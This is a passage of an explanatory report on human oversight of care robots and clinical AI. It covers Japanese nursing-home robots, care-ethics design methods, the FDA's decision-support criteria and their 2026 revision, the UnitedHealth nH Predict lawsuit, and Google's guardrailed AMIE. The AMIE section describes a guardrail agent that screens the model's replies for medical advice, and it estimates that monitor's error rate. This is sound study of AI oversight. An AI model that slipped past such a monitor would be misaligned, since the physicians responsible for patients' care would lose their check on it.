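Estimates of how many Japanese care homes use robots vary. Wright put the share using any robotic device at about 10 percent, while Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* reports that about 26 percent have adopted mobility robots. The figures may cover different years or different machines, since "robot" is a loose term. Government subsidies have helped adoption. According to the World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021), 36 of 47 prefectures offered them in the 2018 fiscal year, typically half the cost of a robot up to 100,000 yen, or about $1,000.

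Experience Life describes a study by a researcher named Lee, who found that Japanese nursing homes with more robots tend to have more staff. The link was strongest for monitoring robots, which alert staff when, for example, a resident is about to fall out of bed. Lee suggests that robots help homes fill vacancies by making the job easier. That is plausible, but funding could also explain the link, since a well-funded home can afford more robots and more staff.

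Robots that handle people are less advanced. Giulia De Togni of the University of Edinburgh, writing in Asia Times (2026), describes a humanoid robot lifting a mannequin from a bed in a Tokyo laboratory. Engineers had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. Many of the robots she observed worked in cleared rooms with engineers standing by, and people controlled some partly or entirely remotely. Some of the carers she spoke to wanted help with lifting, but others feared that care would become impersonal. All her participants, including the developers, agreed that robots should never fully replace human carers.

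Hospital staff can also end up looking after the robot. *Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward* describes a remotely operated robot that researchers brought to a Finnish neurology ward. People held doors for it, moved rugs out of its way and dressed it in protective clothing, and its operators stopped for a few hours between training sessions to protect its neck. A better machine would remove some of this work, but a hospital that counts only the minutes a robot saves will overestimate the robot's value.

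### Care-centred value-sensitive design

A method from the philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe could have identified many of Sakura's problems before anyone bought a robot. *Designing Robots for Care* (van Wynsberghe, 2012) builds on value-sensitive design, an approach from computing in which designers decide early which moral values a system should serve. Critics had complained that it doesn't establish which values matter. Van Wynsberghe takes hers from care ethics, which judges care by the relationships and responsibilities involved.

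The method applies to a *care practice*. Van Wynsberghe sets two conditions for one: it responds to a person's need, and it meets that need through interaction in which both the carer and the person receiving care take part. She borrows four stages of care from the political theorist Joan Tronto, each with its own value:

- Someone notices a need, which takes *attentiveness*.
- Someone accepts the task of meeting it, which takes *responsibility*.
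- Someone does the physical work, which takes *competence*.
- The person receiving care responds, showing whether the care met the need. The value here is *reciprocity*.

Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a Delft University of Technology thesis, summarises the method in six steps:

1. Describe the practice in detail as it works without the robot.
2. Identify its values, and who has which role and responsibility.
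3. Describe the robot's abilities and appearance.
4. Analyse the practice again with the robot in it.
5. Compare the two analyses.
6. Recommend changes to the design or to policy.

Designers can return to earlier steps when they have a new prototype.

Van Wynsberghe's *Understanding the complexity of care in context* uses the example of lifting a nursing home resident from bed. The first step is to describe the setting, the people and the equipment, including the bed, the curtain and any hoist. The second is to identify what else happens during a lift. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe point out that a nurse can make eye contact, talk with the patient and check her physical and neurological condition. The patient is also learning whether she can trust this nurse, which may affect whether she later admits to a symptom or takes her medicine.

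Van Wynsberghe then compares two Japanese robots. RI-MAN lifts a patient by itself. HAL is an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a nurse wears to take some of the weight. The table compares them with an ordinary hoist, which the nurse operates by remote control.

| Value | Ordinary hoist | RI-MAN | HAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | The nurse is present but may be watching the remote control | Depends on the robot | The nurse and patient can attend to each other |
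| Responsibility | Shared by nurse and hoist; the patient trusts the hoist because she trusts the nurse and the institution | Depends on the robot, which the patient has to trust | Shared by nurse and robot |
| Competence | The hoist controls angle and speed well but has no social skill | Depends on the robot | Shared: the robot bears weight and the nurse guides the lift |
| Reciprocity | The nurse judges whether the lift has worked | Depends on the robot | The patient responds to the nurse |

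Van Wynsberghe concludes that HAL is ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes, where patients need to build trust with staff. She leaves open whether RI-MAN might suit someone living at home.

A lifting robot is not necessarily acceptable just because a nurse operates it, though her comparison might suggest so. Carers at Sakura operated Hug themselves and still felt that it came between them and the residents. The ordinary hoist has a similar problem without any AI. It seems to matter more whether the nurse's hands and attention are free for the patient, as they are with HAL. If so, RI-MAN might also be acceptable if a nurse stayed at the bedside and held the patient's hand while it lifted.

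The method's four values focus on the patient and the relationship, so a comparison based on them can easily omit a nurse's injured back. The method also doesn't specify how to weigh a gain in one value against a loss in another. The comparison of the two robots is conceptual and reports no trial in which patients or nurses used them, so it can't show that HAL leads to more trust.

Landuyt tried the method at a robotics company, on a robot that carries goods through hospital corridors. He interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that the two groups understood the care values differently. He also found that the method moves from describing a robot to evaluating it without guiding the engineering work in between. Software written to minimise travel time will favour speed over approachability unless someone changes it. When 20 people, including patients, caregivers and managers, assessed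 the robot's movements, they judged the same behaviour differently depending on the care setting. The engineers found his additions to the method useful, but the robot never touched anyone, so the results provide little evidence about lifting patients.

### Would a patient rather have a machine?

A robot can't take away a patient's worth, so the dispute over dignity is about how patients are treated. In *In the hands of machines?*, Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) imagine a care home where robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain everyone, and residents never have to speak to anyone except each other, relatives and community workers. Sparrow and Sparrow consider this a dystopia because the residents lose human contact and may come to believe that a machine cares about them and is pleased to see them. A resident who believed this might be happy, but she would still be deceived. Sparrow and Sparrow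 propose deliberation that includes older people as an ethical test for robots in aged care.

The deception argument applies much more to Paro than to Hug, because people don't believe that a hoist feels affection for them. As with chatbots, a resident who knows what Paro is hasn't been deceived, but if she has dementia, staff may be unable to find out what she believes. The argument from lost contact applies to any robot that takes over a task people used to do together.

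Sparrow accepts in a later paper that human carers can be rough, hurried or rude, but notes that people widely recognise such treatment as a moral failing. A family can complain about a carer who humiliates their mother, and the carer can apologise and change. If a robot leaves her half-dressed, any complaint has to go to the people who built, bought or supervised it, and the home needs to decide in advance who that is.

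Other writers think robots could both harm and protect dignity. *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) raises six concerns about robots in elder care, including lost privacy and feeling treated as an object. But in a 2014 paper that Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe discuss, Amanda Sharkey notes that a robot doesn't become rude from tiredness or overwork and may protect dignity in that respect. She still thinks many people would find their lives unacceptably impoverished if robots provided most of their care and they had no access to human company.

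Some people may prefer a machine. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe distinguish *goal-directed* activities, which are done for a result such as reaching the wheelchair, from *practice-oriented* activities, which are done largely for their own sake, such as chatting with a friend. Lifting can be either. One woman may value the moment with her carer, while another just wants to get up and would rather have a machine that lets her do it herself. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe think both views are legitimate and that the choice should largely be each woman's own, though a nursing home can't accommodate every preference.

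The case for choice seems even stronger for washing and using the toilet, where a patient may find another person's presence humiliating. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe make a philosophical argument and don't measure how many people feel this way. A washing robot might need cameras, and if someone operates it remotely, as with some of the robots De Togni saw, a stranger may be watching. A home should therefore tell residents who can see them before offering a robot as the private option.

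A resident who prefers a robot's help in the bathroom may still want human company during the rest of the day. As with time saved by software, whether she gets it depends on how the home uses the staff time the robot saves.

### Two proposals for dividing the work

In *The Design-Driven Innovation Path of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Liu (2026) proposes that robots act as "silent partners" to nurses. The robots would do repetitive, strenuous, low-risk work, while staff would keep clinical judgement, emotional communication and authority in emergencies. Liu also prioritises a robot's reliability in messy real-world settings over full automation. The framework is conceptual, based on a literature review, and Liu reports no trial of this division of work.

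Giving robots the physical work and leaving communication to staff works well for delivering linen and cleaning floors. Lifting is harder to assign because it is repetitive and strenuous but not low-risk for a frail patient. Much of the emotional communication at Sakura also took place while carers were lifting patients, washing them or brushing their teeth. A home that gave these tasks to robots would have to create new occasions for that communication.

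Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A nursing perspective on human-AI collaboration in personalized breast cancer care pathways*, propose dividing the work by stage of illness. During diagnosis, AI provides risk scores, the nurse explains them and guides the patient, and a clinician decides. After treatment, AI tracks symptoms and the nurse works out which alerts matter. At the end of life, people lead care, and technology such as smart infusion pumps only helps with comfort. Staff must escalate a case if the AI reports low confidence, if they are using it outside its validated scope, or if they disagree with it and the stakes are high. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also want hospitals to recognise comforting patients and building trust as work, and to protect time for it.

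The paper by Zhang and colleagues mostly concerns software, not robots, and is also conceptual. They say that their suggested measures of success have not been validated. One of their rules could also have the opposite of its intended effect. A clinician who overrides the AI must record its output, the reasons for overriding it, the patient's preferences and the action taken, but the proposal has no similar requirement for a clinician who agrees. On a busy ward, this would make agreeing quicker and encourage automation bias. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of cases, including agreements, would spread the burden of documentation more fairly.

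### Holding the limit when staffing falls

Both proposals assume that enough nurses will be available to do the human part. Wright suspects that expensive robots could pay off only in larger homes with less skilled, lower-paid carers. He also thinks robots could make it easier to employ migrant workers who speak little Japanese, because tasks that once required conversation would become manual. In *Robots vs migrants?* (2019), he therefore rejects the idea that Japan must choose between robots and migrant workers. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe warn that once institutions have many robots, financial pressure may lead them to use the machines regardless of what patients want.

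One safeguard is to design the robot to require a person's involvement. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical "wee-bot" that collects urine samples from children having chemotherapy. The drugs leave toxins in the urine that can pass through a nurse's skin, and nurses often don't have time to put on protective clothing. The robot would enter the bathroom only after a nurse had confirmed that she was present, and it would bring the sample back to her. She would then decide whether to send it to the laboratory or let the robot test it. This would protect the nurse from the toxins while keeping her responsible for the result. But a nurse with too many patients could confirm her presence and then walk away, making her supervision nominal.

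Japan already generally requires care homes to have at least one carer or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024, however, it has allowed some private homes that use monitoring devices and other technology to operate with 0.9 staff for every three residents. For 60 residents, that lowers the minimum from 20 full-time staff to 18. The change is small, but it lets technology reduce a human minimum that should stay the same whatever technology a home uses. Under a headcount rule, an hour a carer spends moving robots around also counts the same as an hour spent with residents. A minimum number of hours of direct care would be better, if it excluded time spent on the machines.

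A right to a human carer would protect individuals more directly. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe argue that people who don't want a machine's help must have a real chance to refuse it, but they are making a moral argument, not describing existing law. The World Medical Association's request for humans-only assessment is non-binding and doesn't mention washing or lifting. To be useful, a right to a human carer would need to limit how long people wait, because a resident who has to wait forty minutes for a person to take her to the toilet will accept the robot.

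Existing technical standards address robot safety rather than staffing. Japan funded work on ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, but a robot can be safe in a home with too few carers. Purchase contracts could address staffing without a new law. A public buyer could require two carers on duty wherever a lifting robot is in use, forbid the home from counting the robot towards its staffing minimum, and reserve the right to return the robot if staff spend less time with residents. Prefectures could attach the same conditions to their subsidies. Inspectors could then compare the robot's log of lifts with the staff rota to check whether a carer could have been at the bedside for each lift.

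## The American legal test for software that only supports a clinician

In the United States, a maker's statement of what its software is for can determine whether the federal government reviews the product before clinicians use it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the law defines a device broadly enough to include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. Many devices need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. If these rules applied to all medical software, they would cover a program that reminds a doctor to order a routine blood test. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition, including software that gives clinicians recommendations they can check for themselves.

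The FDA doesn't test exempt software for accuracy before sale, so the clinician who reads a recommendation may be the first person outside the company to judge it. If she only glances at it, the recommendation may get no independent check. The health secretary can still bring exempt software back under the device rules, after notice and public comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

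### The four criteria

Software must meet four criteria in the Act to qualify. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not legally binding, but makers can use it to anticipate when the FDA might object.

1. *The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns.* A designer may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan. She may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory, but not the stream of readings from a glucose monitor.
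2. *It displays, analyses or prints medical information.* This can be information about the patient, such as symptoms and test results, or general information, such as clinical guidelines. The designer has to choose inputs whose relevance to care has accepted evidence behind it, which rules out a genetic marker that nobody has yet linked to the diagnosis.
3. *It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.* The FDA accepts a list of options, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Software that advises patients or their relatives fails.
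4. *It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently*, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The FDA's definition of a health professional includes nurses, pharmacists, clinical social workers and technologists as well as physicians, so it is much looser than the World Medical Association's "physician-in-the-loop".

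Like the categories in the Illinois therapy law, the criteria match risk only roughly. Software that counts white blood cells on a digital slide is a device because it analyses an image, but a program that drafts a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment, based on the person's diagnosis, age and other illnesses, can now avoid the FDA's device requirements if a clinician finalises the plan.

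All four criteria depend on what the software is intended to do. The main evidence is usually the maker's intended-use statement, a role statement with legal consequences. A useful one might read: "For physicians choosing among antibiotics for adults with a suspected urinary infection who do not need emergency treatment." It specifies the user, the patients, the task and a limit. If the company dropped the last clause and sold the same code for emergencies, it could become a device. The FDA can also consider advertising and design as evidence of intent, so a careful label may not protect a product if salespeople promote it for other uses.

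### What the clinician must be able to see

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the clinician four kinds of information:

- what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients;
- which inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
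- what is known and unknown about this patient, such as a missing test result.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. It qualifies because it names the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and shows whether any expected information was missing from the record. A doctor who disagrees can open the guideline and look for where her patient differs.

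In another example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the legal test, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The labelling states the program's purpose and summarises its performance, but the clinician can't tell which details the program took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data from a suitable mix of patients, or which variables drove the recommendation.

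Two further examples show that disclosure can determine whether a program counts as a device. Both programs, one for cancer and one for depression, rank approved treatments using results from a database of clinical studies. The cancer program qualifies as support software because it gives the clinician the full study reports, notes how strong each study is, and identifies the ones that best match the patient. The depression program doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device. The FDA doesn't compare how often the two programs are right, so a mediocre program with excellent documentation could qualify even if a more accurate one with poor documentation did not.

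Showing the clinician more also has a drawback, because she may rely on a badly calibrated number. Stanford's wards therefore show a planning flag but hide the estimate it is based on. A company selling such a flag might struggle to meet criterion 4, because the clinician couldn't see the basis for the flag. The best compromise is probably to have the clinician record her own view first and then show her everything.

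### Urgent decisions and opaque models

An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even if the software reads only ordinary medical records. The FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias grows when people are rushed. A rushed clinician might follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. Software for urgent decisions is still allowed, but it is regulated as a device, which makes sense when the user can't be expected to catch its mistakes.

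Machine learning creates a different difficulty. The guidance lists it among the methods a developer may use, and the FDA wants adequate background information however complex or proprietary the software is. A company can describe its training data and validation results in plain language even if no one understands how the model combines a thousand variables. That description helps a doctor decide how far to trust the model in general, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. If the model was correct for 85 percent of the test patients, the doctor can't tell from that figure whether it is correct for this one.

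The FDA is less exact on that second question. It says that understanding how the logic applied to the patient "will aid" the clinician, but doesn't define how much she must understand. A list of the most influential variables may only approximate what a complex model did. A large language model's explanation of its own answer can be just as unreliable, as with software that predicts patients' wishes. A more reliable design would have the model cite the guideline passage and test results that support its recommendation. The clinician could then check it against those sources without knowing anything about the model.

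### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on the criteria in September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of that version, despite its title. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute. The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January.

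| Question | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May software offer one recommendation? | No, it fails criterion 3 and is a device | It still fails criterion 3, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| What about a risk score for a disease? | It counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | A score for future cardiovascular events gets the same leniency, but a score for the next 24 hours doesn't |
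| Where does urgency count? | Under criteria 3 and 4 | Under criterion 4 |
| How should the maker explain the method? | With a summary of the logic or methods | With a summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user, which could include the logic or methods |
| What is medical information about a patient? | Information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Information used in or related to a patient's care, if accepted sources support its relevance |

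Moving urgency out of criterion 3 has a limited effect, because software must still meet criterion 4 to be exempt or to benefit from the FDA's leniency. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists the 24-hour cardiovascular score as failing criterion 4.

The treatment of single recommendations and risk scores is the larger change. In 2022 the FDA said it preferred lists because a clinician shown one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. The 2026 guidance still discusses automation bias but omits this explanation. The FDA also removed an example from its list of devices, a program that searched records, prescription patterns and geographical data for people who might be addicted to opioids. The new text doesn't explain how the agency would treat such a program now, and wrongly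 flagging a patient could do them real harm.

The critics had a reasonable legal argument, because the Act exempts software that provides "recommendations" and nothing in the four criteria requires several at once. But the worry about single answers was about how people behave, and changing the legal reading doesn't resolve it. Outsiders had little chance to raise it, because the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call that unusual for changes of this size. They quote the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, who said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

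The leniency is also weaker than an exemption. Software that names a single treatment is still legally a device, and the FDA has only announced that it doesn't intend to enforce the requirements. A later commissioner could reverse that policy without going to Congress.

### One antibiotic under both versions

Suppose a company sells software that recommends one antibiotic for a woman with a urinary infection, based on her symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA gives a very similar example in its 2026 guidance.

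Under either version, the software meets criterion 1 because it analyses no images or signals, and criterion 2 because its inputs are ordinary medical information. It meets criterion 4 if it shows the clinician its sources and the infection isn't an emergency. But under the 2022 version it failed criterion 3, because naming one drug counted as a specific treatment output, so the software was a device. The company could avoid this by showing three antibiotics in ranked order. A tired doctor might well still choose the top one, so a small change in layout could free the product from regulation as a device without making her review any more careful.

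Since January 2026, the company can show just the one drug, but only if no other option is clinically appropriate. The guidance gives no procedure for establishing this. Several antibiotics are reasonable for many infections, and the choice can depend on allergies or local antibiotic resistance. A doctor who is shown one drug isn't well placed to check the claim, because she has to think of the alternatives herself before she can judge whether the software was right to leave them out. A sensible maker would list the rejected options with a reason for each, even though the FDA no longer requires a list.

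Small changes to the product would end the leniency. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail criterion 1. A version for patients with suspected sepsis would fail criterion 4.

Cancer drugs got more favourable treatment. In the Innolitics transcript, software that uses a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result to identify a specific chemotherapy drug is a device. Under the 2026 guidance, software that uses the same information to tell a clinician that the patient belongs to a group for which the FDA has approved a specific chemotherapy drug can be fully exempt if it also meets criterion 4. The two screens might look almost identical, but an oncologist can check the second claim against the drug's label in a minute or two, though she can't determine from the label whether this patient should have the drug.

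### Europe and Britain

In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if a clinician is able to review its recommendations. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, human oversight is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and meeting it doesn't release the maker from the others. EU law also generally treats software that informs diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, so the antibiotic company couldn't avoid regulation there by explaining its recommendation well.

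The FDA's criteria have no equivalent to the overseer's power to reverse the output or stop the system, or to the hospital's duty to appoint someone competent. But the Act doesn't set a minimum time for review. According to the National Law Review, the EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

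Britain is still writing its rules and hasn't yet settled which AI products count as devices, the question that the American criteria address. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, led by doctors from the National Health Service (NHS), published its recommendations in September 2026. The government accepted all 44 in October, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The Commission wants regulators to monitor AI devices for as long as they are in use and rely less on a single assessment before sale. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, has promised draft guidance by December on how makers should manage changes to their devices. In 2027 it will begin consulting on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.

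Lifelong monitoring could reveal problems that a review of the product would miss. For example, if a hospital's doctors stop checking a program's advice, its errors should start to show up in patients' results. The Commission also recognised that clinicians can become a "liability sink", absorbing the blame when AI goes wrong. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors against claims, agrees with the Commission that professionals shouldn't be accountable for "risks they cannot realistically manage". Her organisation stands to benefit from that view, but that view is sound for any clinician who had no real chance to check the output.

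### What the employer does with the software

The main objection to the American test is that it covers what the software displays but not how an employer uses it. In the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the clinician "is expected to have sufficient time and training". The maker can state that expectation honestly and then sell to a clinic that gives doctors ninety seconds per case. The patient could safely wait until tomorrow, so the decision isn't urgent in the FDA's sense, but the doctor has as little time to think as if it were.

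Criterion 4 is defensible as a minimum. The FDA regulates products and can't supervise every clinic's schedule, and even a doctor with plenty of time can't review a recommendation whose basis she can't see. But this doesn't justify assuming that a clinician who can review a recommendation will do so, and studies of AI-drafted replies to patients give reason to doubt it.

ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes a related point about the British proposals. Regulation can require transparency or responsibility, but the habits that develop on wards will influence how staff use the software. Some of those habits now take the form of instructions to the software itself. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, a theoretical paper, note that an organisation can tell an AI agent in plain language when to escalate a claim or how to summarise a medical message.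 Such a rule may have no owner, version history or record of testing. A regulator who examined only the original product would never see it.

### nH Predict: a guide or a rule?

A lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth concerns this gap between a tool's stated role and its use. The tool, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care, such as a nursing home stay, after leaving hospital. The patients in the case belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. If the insurer stops paying too early, a patient who can't yet walk safely may have to go home or pay for the care herself.

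UnitedHealth has said that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The patients and families who sued in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used the predictions in place of clinicians' judgement and wrongly ended payment. They also allege that it gave staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

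For a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1 percent margin is less than five hours. Employees with such a target would have almost no room to disagree with the software, even if it showed them all its data and had a working override button. UnitedHealth's description and the allegation could both be accurate, because a company can design a tool as a guide and then manage its staff as if the output were a rule. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth did this.

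So far the court has ruled only on which claims may proceed, what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over and which defences it may raise, not on whether the claims are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025) reports that he allowed contract claims based on the plans' own terms, and later confirmed that only claims for breaches of those terms had survived.

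The remaining case depends heavily on how the plan documents described the role of clinicians. The documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that using nH Predict was inconsistent with this (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that the tool predicts badly. The insurer may have included the statement for reassurance, but a court could enforce it.

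UnitedHealth opposed disclosing its records in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The documents include internal records showing whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports. Those records could settle the dispute about how staff used the tool, which can't be determined from the tool's screen.

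In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth change its answer to the complaint. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that the company wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, which bars damages that would in effect change regulator-approved prices. The plaintiffs objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The ruling doesn't establish that the defence is valid. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

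Litigation is a slow way to enforce a limit, especially for patients this old. UnitedHealth's February 2026 filing lists Carol Clemens and William Hull as plaintiffs in their own names. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), from September, lists representatives of their estates instead.

### Rules for insurers

The FDA's test would probably not have helped these patients, even with stricter criteria. It covers software for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, whereas the disputed use of nH Predict was in deciding what an insurer would pay for. Rules aimed at insurers fit the problem better. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare told Medicare Advantage insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. They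 must consider the patient's own condition, medical history and doctors' recommendations.

States have added their own rules. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The eight state laws that KFF counted in 2026 prohibit insurers from relying solely on AI to deny or reduce coverage. The word "solely" makes the laws easier to pass but also easier to evade, because an insurer whose reviewer approves a hundred denials an hour can claim that it didn't rely solely on AI.

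A regulator could test such a claim by asking how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation. A very low rate would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the software might be right. The regulator would learn more by giving a random sample of the same cases to reviewers who haven't seen the prediction and have no target to meet. If they approved many more days of care, the insurer would have to explain the difference.

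## Google's AMIE and the separation of history-taking from medical advice

In the United States, software that gives recommendations to patients can't qualify as exempt decision support, however well it explains its recommendations. One alternative is for the software to talk with patients and a physician to supply the recommendations. Google researchers have tried this with the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system built on the company's Gemini language models that conducts medical consultations by text chat.

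*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE, a version of the system that interviews patients but may not tell them what is wrong or what to do about it. It then prepares a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician edits these before deciding what to send.

### How guardrailed AMIE works

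The reserved task is giving "individualized medical advice". Vedadi and colleagues define this as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient's needs. These recommendations include tests, referrals and lifestyle changes as well as drugs.

The system has three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The *dialogue agent* conducts the interview. It takes a general history until it can list some possible diagnoses, then asks questions to help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections, invites questions, and tells her that a physician will review the conversation.

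The *guardrail agent* checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice, making at most three attempts so that she doesn't wait too long. The researchers added this check because a worried patient may press for an answer, and a model trained to be helpful may give one. To develop it, they had three medical students label 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. The students' agreement was only 80 percent, so advice is not easy to distinguish from information.

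The check matched the final labels for 96 percent of turns. That figure is probably optimistic because the researchers had used the same conversations to refine the check's instructions. Even with a 4 percent error rate, about 40 percent of 13-turn conversations would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Some of those errors would be false alarms, which only make AMIE say less, and the dialogue agent is also separately instructed not to give advice.

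After the interview, a third agent writes a note in a standard medical format, with the patient's account, any measurements, an assessment and a plan. It then drafts a message to the patient in plain language. The physician reads all this on a screen called the *clinician cockpit*, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript next to the note and the message, so she can check a statement against what the patient wrote. She can edit the note and the message, and must then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

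With AMIE, the patient gets no advice until a physician acts. This prevents unreviewed advice, but the patient may have to wait for an answer. Tennessee's palliative care programme had the opposite default, where a referral went ahead if the clinician did nothing.

One simulated consultation shows how the rule works. An actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain who had lost weight and vomited twice. When AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she said the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can mean bleeding in the stomach. AMIE replied that this could be "a sign of something significant" and asked if she had other questions. It declined to recommend tests. She then asked whether it could be something serious, like cancer. AMIE said it understood her concern but "can't provide a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at this time". It told her she would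 get instructions by email once a doctor had reviewed her case.

AMIE then wrote a note that listed a peptic ulcer first and stomach cancer as a less likely possibility. Its draft message recommended an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach with a camera, and a drug to reduce acid. The reviewing physician approved the message after adding that Zhang should go to hospital if the vomiting returned before anyone had seen her.

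### The simulated trial

Vedadi and colleagues tested the system with 60 scripted scenarios. Half involved conditions that British guidance expects physician assistants to diagnose or manage independently, and the rest involved other conditions. An actor played each scenario three times, once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants treat patients under varying degrees of physician supervision.

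The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote their own notes and messages. More experienced physicians then reviewed every case without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

| Measure | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
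| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

AMIE therefore kept to the rule about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), instead reports that raters found no AMIE consultation that "definitely" contained individual advice. That is true, but this standard is easier to meet because it leaves out the less certain cases. Only one rater judged each consultation, which is a weakness given how often the medical students had disagreed.

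AMIE's questions covered 64.2 percent of the warning signs on each scenario's checklist, compared with 40.0 and 51.7 percent for the two groups of clinicians. The actors also rated it higher for listening and empathy. Its notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case AMIE missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, and so gave too little weight to an inflamed gallbladder as a possible diagnosis. Plans were weaker than diagnoses in every group. AMIE's plans covered 38.5 percent of the steps the scenarios called for, and the clinicians' plans covered about a third.

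These results don't show that AMIE is better than clinicians at their ordinary work, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. The clinicians were typing instead of talking, had no training in the procedure, and had to withhold advice they would normally give. A Gemini model scored whether the diagnoses were correct, though the independent physicians also preferred AMIE's diagnoses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

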